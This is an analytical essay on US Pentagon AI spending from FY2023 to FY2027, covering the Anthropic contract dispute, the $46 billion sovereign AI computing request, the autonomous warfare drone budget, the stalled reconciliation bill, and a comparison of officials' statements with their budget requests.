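In early 2026 the Pentagon lost access to a leading model in a dispute mainly about terms of use rather than price. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that Anthropic let the department use its technology for "all lawful uses", and threatened to cut ties if it refused. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions, including one on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop military contractors from using its products, and signed an agreement with OpenAI, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article.

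The Pentagon was using the Anthropic models it gave up. According to the same article, they were widely available in the department through Palantir, whose software already had approval for classified work, and the Pentagon separately used them to analyze imagery and other intelligence. Replacing them meant retraining people and rebuilding software, and the $2.0 million obligation includes none of that cost.

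Fortune reported that by 28 February, Anthropic's $200 million agreement had been canceled and President Trump had ordered every federal department to stop using its models, with six months to phase them out. If the order remained in force, that period ended in late August 2026. The supply-chain label was still in place in early March. Later negotiations or court rulings could have changed either measure.

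The money at stake was small for both sides. Fortune put Anthropic's expected revenue for the year at $18 billion or more, so even the full ceiling would have been about 1 percent of it. The label could have cost Anthropic much more, because companies that work for the military might have had to drop it as well. The Pentagon applied this pressure without requesting any money from Congress.

In June 2025, OpenAI said that its agreement required the Pentagon to comply with the company's usage policies, according to TechSpot. By February 2026, the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's limits on lawful uses, at least not from Anthropic. The published obligation to OpenAI stayed at $2.0 million over the same period, so spending data alone would not have revealed the most important change in the relationship.

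It is less clear how far the Pentagon's position differed from one company to another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI defended its new agreement by claiming that the safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic had not yet commented on whether OpenAI's safeguards would do as much to prevent fully autonomous weapons. If OpenAI was right, the Pentagon accepted similar limits in another form, and its dispute with Anthropic was partly over who would enforce them. Otherwise, the Pentagon got broader permission by changing suppliers. It had also agreed with xAI to use Grok on classified systems.

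Terms, then, limited the Pentagon's access to Anthropic's models more than money did. The Pentagon could still get frontier models from other suppliers, and GenAI.mil passed 1.2 million users within three months of the break with Anthropic.

The dispute involved a sacrifice, as revealed preference requires, but it supports opposite readings. Officials who considered frontier models interchangeable could drop one without much regret. Officials who thought AI would soon be decisive in war, or in everything, could refuse to let a private company decide how they used it. Hegseth's demand is consistent with either belief, and with the simpler belief that the military should not take orders from its contractors.

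## Testing the reading on the fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for FY2027, including $46 billion for AI computing that the government would own. Its three previous requests showed no purchase of that kind. The public-preparation hypothesis predicts large government-owned data centers, so the new request is a useful check on any conclusion from the earlier requests that officials saw AI only as office software and military equipment.

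The Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion as ordinary discretionary funding and $350 billion through reconciliation. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the reconciliation request. The table shows four items for AI and autonomy.

| Item | FY2027 request | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Drones, defenses against drones, and the logistics and staff to use them |
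| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers and chips |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | $500 million | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

All of this was in the reconciliation request except $1.0 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

The department says only that the $2.4 billion will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and assigns it to a research line for joint military operations. The $500 million goes to Alpha-1, the budget line that includes the Frontier AI initiative, and is nearly as much as the previous year's entire Alpha-1 request.

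MeriTalk gives a total of $58.5 billion for "AI and joint command and control", which includes the $46 billion and systems such as Maven. This is another crosscut that mixes AI with the networks commanders use to direct forces, so, like the autonomy total for FY2026, it can't be compared with the $1.8 billion for AI in FY2025.

### Finding the $46 billion in the exhibits

An attachment to the overview lists the computing money in three places.

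| Account | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion | 64% |
| Operations, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion | 27% |
| Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion | 9% |

The $29.5 billion is for what officials call the AI Arsenal initiative. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the money would pay for building secure data centers at several sites at the same time. It would also pay for a first fleet of AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The data centers would meet the standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence.

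The Defense Information Systems Agency runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing and networks. Its $12.3 billion is in operating accounts, which usually pay for services, staff and electricity, so some of the money may go to renting machines from contractors. The department plans to invest in some computing that contractors would own and operate, even though it calls the whole program "sovereign".

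Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* correctly found a new procurement line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had no money in FY2025 or FY2026. But it gave that line's $4.2 billion as the price of the whole program, although the line was the smallest part of it. The full request was eleven times as large. Of that, $29.5 billion was in a line titled "Major Equipment, OSD", which anyone searching for "artificial intelligence" would miss. Deltek's keyword search overcounted, because it counted entire missile programs as AI.

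Adding up the whole "Major Equipment" line would also give the wrong answer. The reconciliation request puts another $1.0 billion there for a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in mines, factories, power generation and AI hardware, among other things.

### From Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, the Biden administration's cheap-drone initiative, which had focused particularly on the Pacific. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, calls the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software that coordinates them.

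The group received $225.9 million in FY2026, so the $54.6 billion request was about 242 times as much. That multiple greatly overstates the growth in drone spending because Replicator's drones were in the services' budgets, whereas the new request puts $53.6 billion into a single research line for the group, some of it for purchases that the services might once have made.

MeriTalk's figure of $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems allows a better comparison, because it appears to cover the same category as the $13.4 billion for FY2026, and it is about four times as large. If it includes the $39.2 billion of the group's reconciliation money that is not for defense against drones, the remaining $14.8 billion is only about a tenth more than the FY2026 figure, and nearly all the growth would have depended on the reconciliation bill.

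The department divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defense against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Operators, exercises and upkeep | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Collaborative autonomy is software that would let many machines work together on a commander's instructions. Its 8 percent share is close to the 9 percent that was for software and other enabling work in the FY2026 autonomy request. The dollar amount was almost four times as large, but the Pentagon still asked mostly for equipment. More than half of the $53.6 billion was for stopping other countries' drones and for keeping American ones supplied, which includes leased sites and thousands of container platforms.

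The department says it is acting on lessons from recent conflicts. Those lessons are enough to explain most of these purchases, as they were for the FY2026 request.

Officials were also reorganizing the armed forces around these weapons. In late September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). A command normally outlasts a single year's budget, so the announcement suggests more strongly than the request does that officials expected a lasting change in how the armed forces fight.

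### Why the Pentagon wanted the computing

The Department of War gives mostly managerial reasons for the $46 billion. It says the Pentagon has been buying disconnected clusters of GPUs as needs arose, and calls this "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Shared infrastructure would avoid duplication and give the government more bargaining power with suppliers.

A bank merging its data centers could give the same reasons, so they fit the ordinary-tool hypothesis. But they explain only why the Pentagon would buy its computing together, not why it needed $46 billion worth. A department that only wanted to stop wasting money on scattered clusters could have done that with a much smaller program.

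The planned uses are more informative. The department wants regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, alongside the combatant commands, which direct military operations. It also wants computing equipment in containers that forces can take into the field. Both are close to what the military-technology hypothesis predicts.

The regional centers would also support a "strategic training core". This could mean a cluster for training the government's own leading models from scratch, which would be strong evidence of public preparation. It could also mean a place to adapt companies' models to classified data, which takes far less computing. The department doesn't define the phrase or give a separate amount for it.

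The budget is large enough for either. Berg and Ho estimated that a project spending $732 billion over three years could support a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In proportion, $29.5 billion would support about 4.8 × 10²⁷, or roughly 240 times the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That assumes the same share of the money goes on hardware and that one training run uses all the hardware for 100 days. But the Pentagon would spread its chips over several sites, and the cost of hardened buildings would leave less money for them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so even a single cluster of this size would not necessarily put the government ahead of the companies.

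The whole $46 billion is about 38 percent of the $122 billion a year that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would take. But MeriTalk says the money is for a multiyear effort, and over four years it would average $11.5 billion a year, or about 9 percent of that annual figure. The $46 billion is also about a ninth of the more than $400 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure that Stanley cited to Congress. The Pentagon could build everything this money would fund and still depend on companies for the leading models.

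One official also told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would be essential to AI across the entire federal government, and connected it to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. In the overview, the department describes the investment as joint and interagency. Computing for other agencies goes beyond what the military-technology hypothesis requires. But the Action Plan also gives officials a simpler motive, because the President had already told the government to build AI infrastructure and a large request would show that the Pentagon was complying.

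The department never mentions AGI in the overview. It uses the word "transformative", but to describe the effect of new missiles on readiness. The justification books for FY2027 run to thousands of pages, so AGI may come up elsewhere. But in the part of the request that justifies its largest AI purchase, the Pentagon does not forecast what AI will become.

### Other signs in the same request

The rest of the reconciliation request gives little sign that officials were reorganizing the department around AI. They requested $48.7 billion for critical minerals and $47.0 billion for munitions, each slightly more than for AI computing. They also requested slightly more for repairing barracks and other facilities ($29.9 billion) than for new data centers and supercomputers ($29.5 billion). AI computing had become one of several very large priorities, a big change from the years of $1.8 billion requests,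 but it was not ahead of the others.

The Pentagon also did not cut back on weapons with long service lives. It requested $6.7 billion for 53 more F-35 fighters and described the goal of its aviation money as "sustained investments in crewed combat platforms". Pilots would fly those aircraft for decades. Unchanged weapons plans are only weak evidence, but these support the same reading as the FY2026 request.

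The data centers would partly fill one gap in the earlier requests, the protection of model weights. Facilities built to intelligence standards would protect any weights stored inside them, including copies from companies, but not the originals on the companies' own servers. The planned two-thirds cut to the office for operational testing would widen another gap, in evaluation.

The Pentagon's plans for later years are less clear. In the overview, it says that future budgets will continue its payments to submarine builders and include a second hospital ship, but it says nothing similar about AI computing. Chips need replacing after a few years and data centers always need power, so a government that meant to stay near the frontier would have to keep paying. The omission may mean that officials had not planned that far ahead, or that they intended to put the later costs in the regular budget.

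Taken at face value, the $46 billion counts against the ordinary-tool hypothesis, which predicts ordinary cloud capacity. It also counts against the idea that officials expected transformative AI but would leave it to companies, unless officials needed enormous capacity to run the companies' models. It is consistent with both the military-technology hypothesis and public preparation. The timing matches Aschenbrenner's forecast that Washington would begin to consider a national AI project around 2026 or 2027, but a plan for regional military computing could have appeared in the same year for other reasons.

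### What happened to the reconciliation bill

The administration had reason to think reconciliation could work, since Congress had passed a large defense package that way in July 2025. Republicans used the process again in 2026 to fund immigration enforcement, so the Pentagon's $350 billion would need a third bill. When officials presented the request in April, Breaking Defense already described the chances of passage as poor because of the November midterm elections.

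Senior Republicans soon expressed the same doubts. On 9 June, *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Mitch McConnell, who chairs its defense subcommittee, did not expect a third bill with defense money to pass. The title of Novelly (2026), *'A terrible risk'*, suggests how Senate appropriators regarded the plan.

In July, House Republicans proposed a package with $60 billion for defense (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). The House approved the budget resolution behind it by two votes. Even if all $60 billion had gone to the drone and computing programs, it would have covered only about 60 percent of their combined $99.6 billion. Defense hawks in the Senate balked because they wanted far more (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). *Senate GOP skeptical* puts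 the House plan at $73 billion, counting intelligence as well as the Pentagon. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterms.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, which left Republicans only a few weeks to pass a bill with their votes alone. President Trump urged senators on 12 November to act "IMMEDIATELY". Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on 18 November that he still didn't know whether the votes existed, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. He wanted the Pentagon to tell his colleagues that "we're running out of everything", which supports spending on missiles more than on data centers.

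Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said more bluntly that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He suggested that a version with around $100 billion for defense might have a better chance, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. That amount would almost exactly match the drone and computing requests. But Rogers wanted a smaller bill to deal with "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

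Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense subcommittee, told Defense Daily that he saw "no path forward" even for a smaller bill (*No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*). In early December, Trump insisted that the $1.5 trillion for national defense, which includes some spending outside the Pentagon, "cannot be cut!" By then reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

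The regular budget was late too. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing another that would run until late March. Eight months after the Pentagon requested the $46 billion, Congress had not passed either of the bills that could have provided it.

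### What the Senate committee moved into the regular budget

On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a defense bill that would put nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding. The main amounts in the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, are $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome missile defense, $5.7 billion for the F-35 and $3.0 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

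Whether the committee moved any AI computing money is unconfirmed. The committee does not list computing alongside these programs. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* compares the bill with the administration's request and mentions the $46 billion for computing, but reports no matching Senate amount. If the four amounts above are all transfers, they total $58.7 billion, which leaves about $10 billion for everything else. In that case, the committee moved at most a little over a fifth of the computing request, and it may have moved none.

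The drone program did slightly better. The extra $3.0 billion is less than 6 percent of the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request, but it is thirteen times what the group received in FY2026, so it would still be rapid growth. The committee spread the money across the services instead of leaving it all with the group.

This $3.0 billion is stronger evidence of priorities than the much larger request, because the committee had to take the money from other items. It recommended $92.0 billion more than the Pentagon's regular request in areas such as munitions and drones but kept the total $25 million below the amount requested, which meant taking about $92 billion from the rest of the request. For example, it would pay for several ships in installments, partly to free money for munitions.

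The Senate Appropriations Committee objected mainly to the method of funding, so its choices don't show that its members thought little of AI. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, and that "one-time infusions of cash" do not provide them. House appropriators called the reconciliation strategy "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reports. The argument about steady orders fits a missile factory with years of orders better than a new data center, which may be why munitions received most of the money.

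The House defense bill would also require scrutiny of proposals to build data centers on military bases, according to Picon (2026) in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. If that requirement applied to the Pentagon's own data centers, it could delay them even after Congress had provided the money.

The Senate bill was only a proposal, and the final version could still have added money for computing. Collins had not announced when the committee would debate the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

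### How firmly the Pentagon sought the money

Hurst defended the use of reconciliation when he presented the request. He told reporters that the department had put high-priority items there because it would have more flexibility over when to commit the money, because some increases were meant to be one-time, and because the technology for efforts such as Golden Dome and the drone group was changing quickly.

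The argument about flexibility applies well to AI computing, though Hurst did not use that example. Operating money normally expires after one year and procurement money after three, while the Pentagon has until September 2029 to use money from the 2025 reconciliation law. A department that has yet to build its data centers would do better to wait and buy faster chips when the buildings are ready than to buy this year's chips and store them.

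The idea of a one-time increase fits less well. Buildings are a one-time expense, but $12.3 billion of the request was in an operating account, and most expenses in such accounts recur every year. Fast-changing technology also can't explain the $350 billion as a whole, which included barracks repairs, mineral stockpiles and fireboats. The committee especially criticized the $43.4 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, and called paying for these with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms".

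Senate appropriators also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. That is slower than with ordinary appropriations, but faster than committing the money evenly over the four years available. Hurst also presented the slower pace as an advantage. The more serious drawback was that the requested money would arrive only if a separate bill passed.

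The Pentagon could have protected itself against that. It put $1.0 billion for the drone group in the regular request, so the group would get something if reconciliation failed, but it seems to have done nothing similar for the computing program. MeriTalk reports a total of $46 billion for the program across the regular and reconciliation requests, the same amount as in the reconciliation request alone. A first installment of $5 billion would have been less than 0.5 percent of the $1.1 trillion regular request, and the Senate committee later showed that far larger sums could fit under nearly the same total.

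Officials who thought government computing was essential before transformative AI arrived would have had a strong reason to secure that first installment. Officials may have left it out because they were confident Congress would pass the bill, or because the White House wanted its most prominent programs in one package. In October, Hegseth said the goal was still the full $1.5 trillion, "come hell or high water". But nothing else in the Pentagon's budget had to shrink to make room for the $46 billion, so the request required less sacrifice than its size suggests.

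In the earlier worked example, a large computing purchase was twice as likely if officials expected transformative AI, so it raised an observer's estimate of the probability that they did from 20 percent to 33 percent. Officials who didn't expect it could ask more readily for money that took nothing from their other programs. With invented probabilities of 0.4 for such a request from officials who expected transformative AI and 0.3 from those who didn't, the estimate would rise only to 25 percent.

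As the 11 December deadline approached, the White House sent Congress a list of exemptions it wanted in the next stopgap law, since such laws normally restrict new programs. The list was another chance for the administration to show its priorities. Defense Daily's headline on it mentions munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome, but not AI computing. The full list may be longer.

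## Comparing the money with what officials said

From 2023 to 2026, the officials who shaped the Pentagon's AI budget requests mostly said publicly that AI was useful, that the United States was racing China for it, or that it would change how wars are fought. The amounts they requested fit those claims fairly well. The clearest predictions of AGI came from a former White House adviser and a commission that advises Congress, neither of which could add money to the defense budget.

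### How to match a statement to a request

A speech and a budget figure from the same year may be unrelated, because officials settle most of a request long before they publish it. A fair comparison takes four steps.

1. Establish what the speaker could do about the amount. A defense secretary can change it, an adviser can argue for a change, and a general at a conference may be able to do neither.
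2. Find the first request that was still open when the person spoke. Someone who spoke in June 2026 could influence the FY2028 request, but Congress had already had the FY2027 request since April.
3. Sort the claim. The speaker may be saying that AI is useful, that it is a race, that it will change warfare, or that AGI or transformative AI is near.
4. Compare the claim with money for the same thing. Office chatbots go with the first claim and drones with the third, so one AI total can't serve for all four.

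A secretary who presents a budget request to Congress is explaining decisions already made, so the testimony will usually match the money. Statements officials made while the amount could still change are better evidence of what they expected.

### Austin, Hicks and Martell

In July 2021 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, told a conference on emerging technology that advances such as AI were changing the face and pace of warfare. He promised the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center nearly $1.5 billion over five years, or about $300 million a year. In FY2023 the main development line of the CDAO, which had absorbed the center, was $274.9 million. That is close to the yearly amount Austin promised, though the comparison is rough because the CDAO had taken on other work by then.

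The Pentagon's budget documents gave no AI total for FY2023. Austin told the House Armed Services Committee that the request included $2 billion for AI research, according to an article on the website of the 433rd Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. If his figure covered the same programs as the later totals, the $1.8 billion requested for FY2024 was a cut of about a tenth, and the AI request had already doubled a year earlier. But he may have counted more programs or rounded up.

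When Austin presented the FY2024 request in March 2023, he described it as driven by competition with China and stressed its record research budget. In his written statement on FY2025 to the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2024, he mentioned AI only in lists of programs covered by $14.5 billion for cyberspace, skills the department wanted to recruit, and subjects of cooperation with Australia and Britain. He gave more space to climate change. He used the word "transformative" for the year's changes to American forces and bases in Asia, not for AI.

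His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, deserves more attention because she led much of the annual program review. She made a strong claim about war in August 2023, when she announced Replicator as a way to overcome China's advantage in numbers. A week later she said the department would not ask for new money for it in FY2024 and would fund it mostly by moving existing money, because "not all problems need new money". Officials later put its cost at about $500 million in each of FY2024 and FY2025. The FY2025 amount was 0.06 percent of that year's request.

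She was more cautious about general-purpose models. In November 2023, when the FY2025 request was under review, she said the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, but that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. An official with that view would fund trials and testing, which is consistent with a flat AI request.

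In May 2023 Craig Martell, the CDAO's first permanent chief, told a conference that he was "scared to death" of generative AI. He was worried about people believing fluent but false text and adversaries using the models for disinformation, rather than about transformative AI. His office's strategy that year put good data at the base of a "hierarchy of needs" for AI. That closely matches the CDAO's budget line, which paid for data platforms.

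### Hegseth and Michael

The FY2026 autonomy request is the best example of a large sum accompanied by modest claims. On 18 June 2025, eight days before officials gave the $13.4 billion figure, Pete Hegseth told senators that drones were "a reality of the modern battlefield" and promised robust investment in them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Gillibrand Grills Hegseth on DoD UAS Posture* points out that the budget documents then available gave no details to support the promise. Hegseth made no forecast about AI, and the request didn't depend on one.

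Emil Michael became under secretary for research and engineering in 2025 and is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He has had direct influence over the CDAO's budget since the office moved into his organization. In September 2025, while officials were reviewing the FY2027 request, he said he wanted AI "on every desktop" (Nextgov, *Pentagon research official wants to have AI on every desktop*, 2025). By December, wide deployment of AI was his top priority (Nextgov, *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says*, 2025).

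GenAI.mil opened that month, and Hegseth announced that the future of American warfare was "spelled AI". His claim was about war, but the product was a set of chatbots for the department's staff, with no published price. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, said that up to 2 million people a week were using it, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department before it opened (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). Most of that growth in use would not be visible in a budget total.

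In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". Fortune (2026) reports that Michael summarized the department's approach as "speed defines victory in the AI era". The FY2027 request then included $500 million for AI Pace Setting Projects. This is the most direct match between a statement and a budget item in any of the four years, and it supports a claim about a military race. Michael grouped AI with hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, which few people expect to transform society.

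At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Michael said that chips, power, innovation and capital gave the United States a "six to 12 month lead" over China in AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He also accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The $46 billion for government computing would buy chips and power, but private companies held the lead he described.

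Michael has been clearer about what he doesn't believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic, warned that AI insiders thought the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael dismissed such fears, along with the idea that AI would put 40 percent of Americans out of work, as a "doom loop", according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal. Someone can reject extinction and still expect AGI, but a person who also rejects mass unemployment probably doesn't expect anything like the industrial revolution within a few years.

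Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* reports Michael's view that the department is in the early stages of a transformation that compresses years of progress into months. This is a claim about how the military will fight and work, so counting it as a prediction of transformative AI would repeat the mistake made with Martell's quotation.

### Statements from the White House

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called AI an "era-defining technology". He told agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies and to consider large-scale AI when they planned new computing facilities. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said the same day that the government had to prepare for a whole range of outcomes in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

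These instructions look more like a plan to leave transformative AI to companies, while helping with their security, than a plan to build it with public money. The memorandum also provided no funding. Like most presidential memoranda, it said agencies would carry it out subject to the availability of appropriations. The National Security Council staff who prepare such documents don't set the Pentagon's budget amounts. Biden could have added money to the FY2026 request, which was still under review, but he had less than three months left in office, and Trump's appointees finished the request.

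Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that systems fitting the term AGI would probably arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. The administration he worked for had requested a flat $1.8 billion for AI in FY2025, so a small Pentagon request was compatible with a senior adviser's belief that AGI was close. However, he had no authority over that request and may not have held this view when officials prepared it.

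President Trump has more control over defense money than any adviser, but the words he uses are a poor guide to what he expects from AI. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from six technology companies signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and provides no defense money, which the executives could not have provided anyway. It was also signed too late to affect the FY2027 request.

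"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person. But Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains that Trump had adopted "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the accord's title is very weak evidence that he expects such a system. Other officials picked up the phrase. In November General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, promised to "aggressively pursue super intelligence, advanced computing, and autonomous systems", according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. He was probably using Trump's name for the Air Force's AI programs rather than describing a program to build superintelligence.

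### The recommendation for an AGI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Congressional leaders appoint the commission's twelve members to advise them on China, and it has no power over the budget. The commission asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for a rating that would put AI suppliers' orders ahead of others, but it did not say how much money Congress should provide.

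The FY2026 request contained no such program. Officials had time to add one, since the new administration spent months revising the request. The nearest item in the 2025 reconciliation law was $250 million for an "artificial intelligence ecosystem". In the FY2026 authorization act, Congress told the Pentagon to create a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. A committee costs almost nothing, so the provision is better evidence that legislators were curious about AGI than that they expected it.

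The $46 billion in the FY2027 request is much closer in scale to the commission's proposal. But the commission wanted the government to pay companies to reach AGI, while the Pentagon asked mainly for its own data centers and never mentioned AGI in its justification. Based on the timing, the commission's recommendation could have influenced the budget one cycle later. The President's July 2025 AI Action Plan is a more likely explanation, because officials connected the money to it.

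The table matches the main statements with the first request each could have influenced.

| Request | Speaker | Claim | Matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | Austin, July 2021 | AI is changing warfare | $2 billion for AI research |
| FY2025 | Hicks, August 2023 | Cheap autonomous systems can offset China's numbers | About $500 million for Replicator |
| FY2025 | Martell, 2023 | AI is useful if the data are good | $371.8 million for the CDAO's main development line |
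| FY2026 | Biden, October 2024 | AI is a race and will define an era | No separate amount |
| FY2026 | The commission, November 2024 | The country should race to AGI | None |
| FY2026 | Hegseth, June 2025 | Drones are already part of war | $13.4 billion for autonomy |
| FY2027 | Michael, September 2025 | AI is useful to everyone in the department | No published amount for GenAI.mil |
| FY2027 | Hegseth and Michael, early 2026 | The fastest side will win the AI race | $500 million for pace-setting projects and $46.0 billion for computing |
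| FY2028 or later | Trump, September 2026 | Companies should police their own AI | Request not yet published |

Austin's July 2021 remark could also have influenced the FY2024 request, which included $1.8 billion for AI. The link between officials' remarks and the $46.0 billion is the least certain, because the reasons the department gave for that figure were mostly about managing its computing better.

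### Whether the AI strategy lacks money

*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the administration ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI without paying for the software. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on rapid AI adoption across the government, and three days later he issued a memorandum with similar orders for the national security agencies. Military commands mostly buy AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and fuel. The war with Iran, which began in February, had drained those accounts.

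The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money on 24 June, including $67.1 billion for defense. Lackey complains that none of it was dedicated to AI software. The request would refill the operating accounts, but each command would still have to choose between software and flight hours. He wants Congress to add a separate line for AI software.

He works for Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled planning software to military commands, and he discloses that the company would benefit. His argument therefore needs checking, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because a supplier may well be among the first to notice that customers can't pay.

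The FY2027 request contradicts the article's title, but not all of its argument. It included $46 billion for AI computing and more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. But the money would mostly buy infrastructure and one large command system, and Congress had not provided the computing funds. None of the requested money could help a command that was short of cash in the summer of 2026.

The evidence from that summer is mixed. GenAI.mil grew from 1.2 million users in May to as many as 2 million a week in September, so the shortage of money did not stop adoption. But the department provides that service centrally, and Lackey is concerned with the specialized tools that commands buy themselves. The Navy cuts he cites were to training exercises, flight hours and recruit instruction. They show that money was short, but not that AI software lost funding.

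The emergency request also included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown. A tenth of that, $510 million, would exceed the request for the pace-setting projects, so the lack of a labeled amount doesn't mean there was no money. The new orders came in June, too late for the budget published in April, so the FY2028 request is the first full test of whether the administration will pay for them.

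Lackey has a good case that one kind of buyer was short of money in one year, but his argument is much weaker evidence about whether the administration believed its own orders. A commander may expect a great deal from AI and still cancel a software license to keep pilots flying that month.

### What Michael offered to give up

On 12 June 2026, Michael said that if Congress refused the $350 billion reconciliation bill, officials would consider how many "exquisite weapons and systems" they were "willing to sacrifice in place of low-cost autonomous weapons", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). He was speaking at the Hudson Institute's event *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). ExecutiveGov repeated the remark in October without its date, which makes it look like a response to the bill's later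 collapse.

This remark deserves more weight than another speech about the future of war because it involves giving something up. But it was conditional, Michael named no weapon, and Congress would have to approve any large trade. "Congress does appropriations," he said, and the department does the best it can with what it receives.

The trade would be hard to make. The drone group wanted $53.6 billion from reconciliation, eight times the $6.7 billion requested for 53 F-35 fighters. Giving up all of those aircraft would have replaced less than half of the $16.9 billion meant for buying uncrewed systems. The F-35 money was also in the reconciliation request, so it would disappear along with the drone money if reconciliation failed, and any cuts to fund the drones would have to come from weapons in the regular budget.

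In November the Senate committee did nearly the opposite, adding $4.1 billion to buy 25 more F-35s on top of its $3.0 billion for the drone group, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*. This is evidence about senators' priorities rather than Michael's, but it shows that a Pentagon official can offer to give up a fighter that Congress wants to keep.

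Hegseth did not sound ready for a trade either. At an Army conference on 14 October, he said he still wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, and at least $350 billion overall. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) adds that Pentagon officials had acknowledged that they might instead move some priorities into regular bills or put them off until FY2028. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) treats the $50 billion as separate from the $53.6 billion, but they are almost certainly the same money, because the $53.6 billion was already in the reconciliation request.

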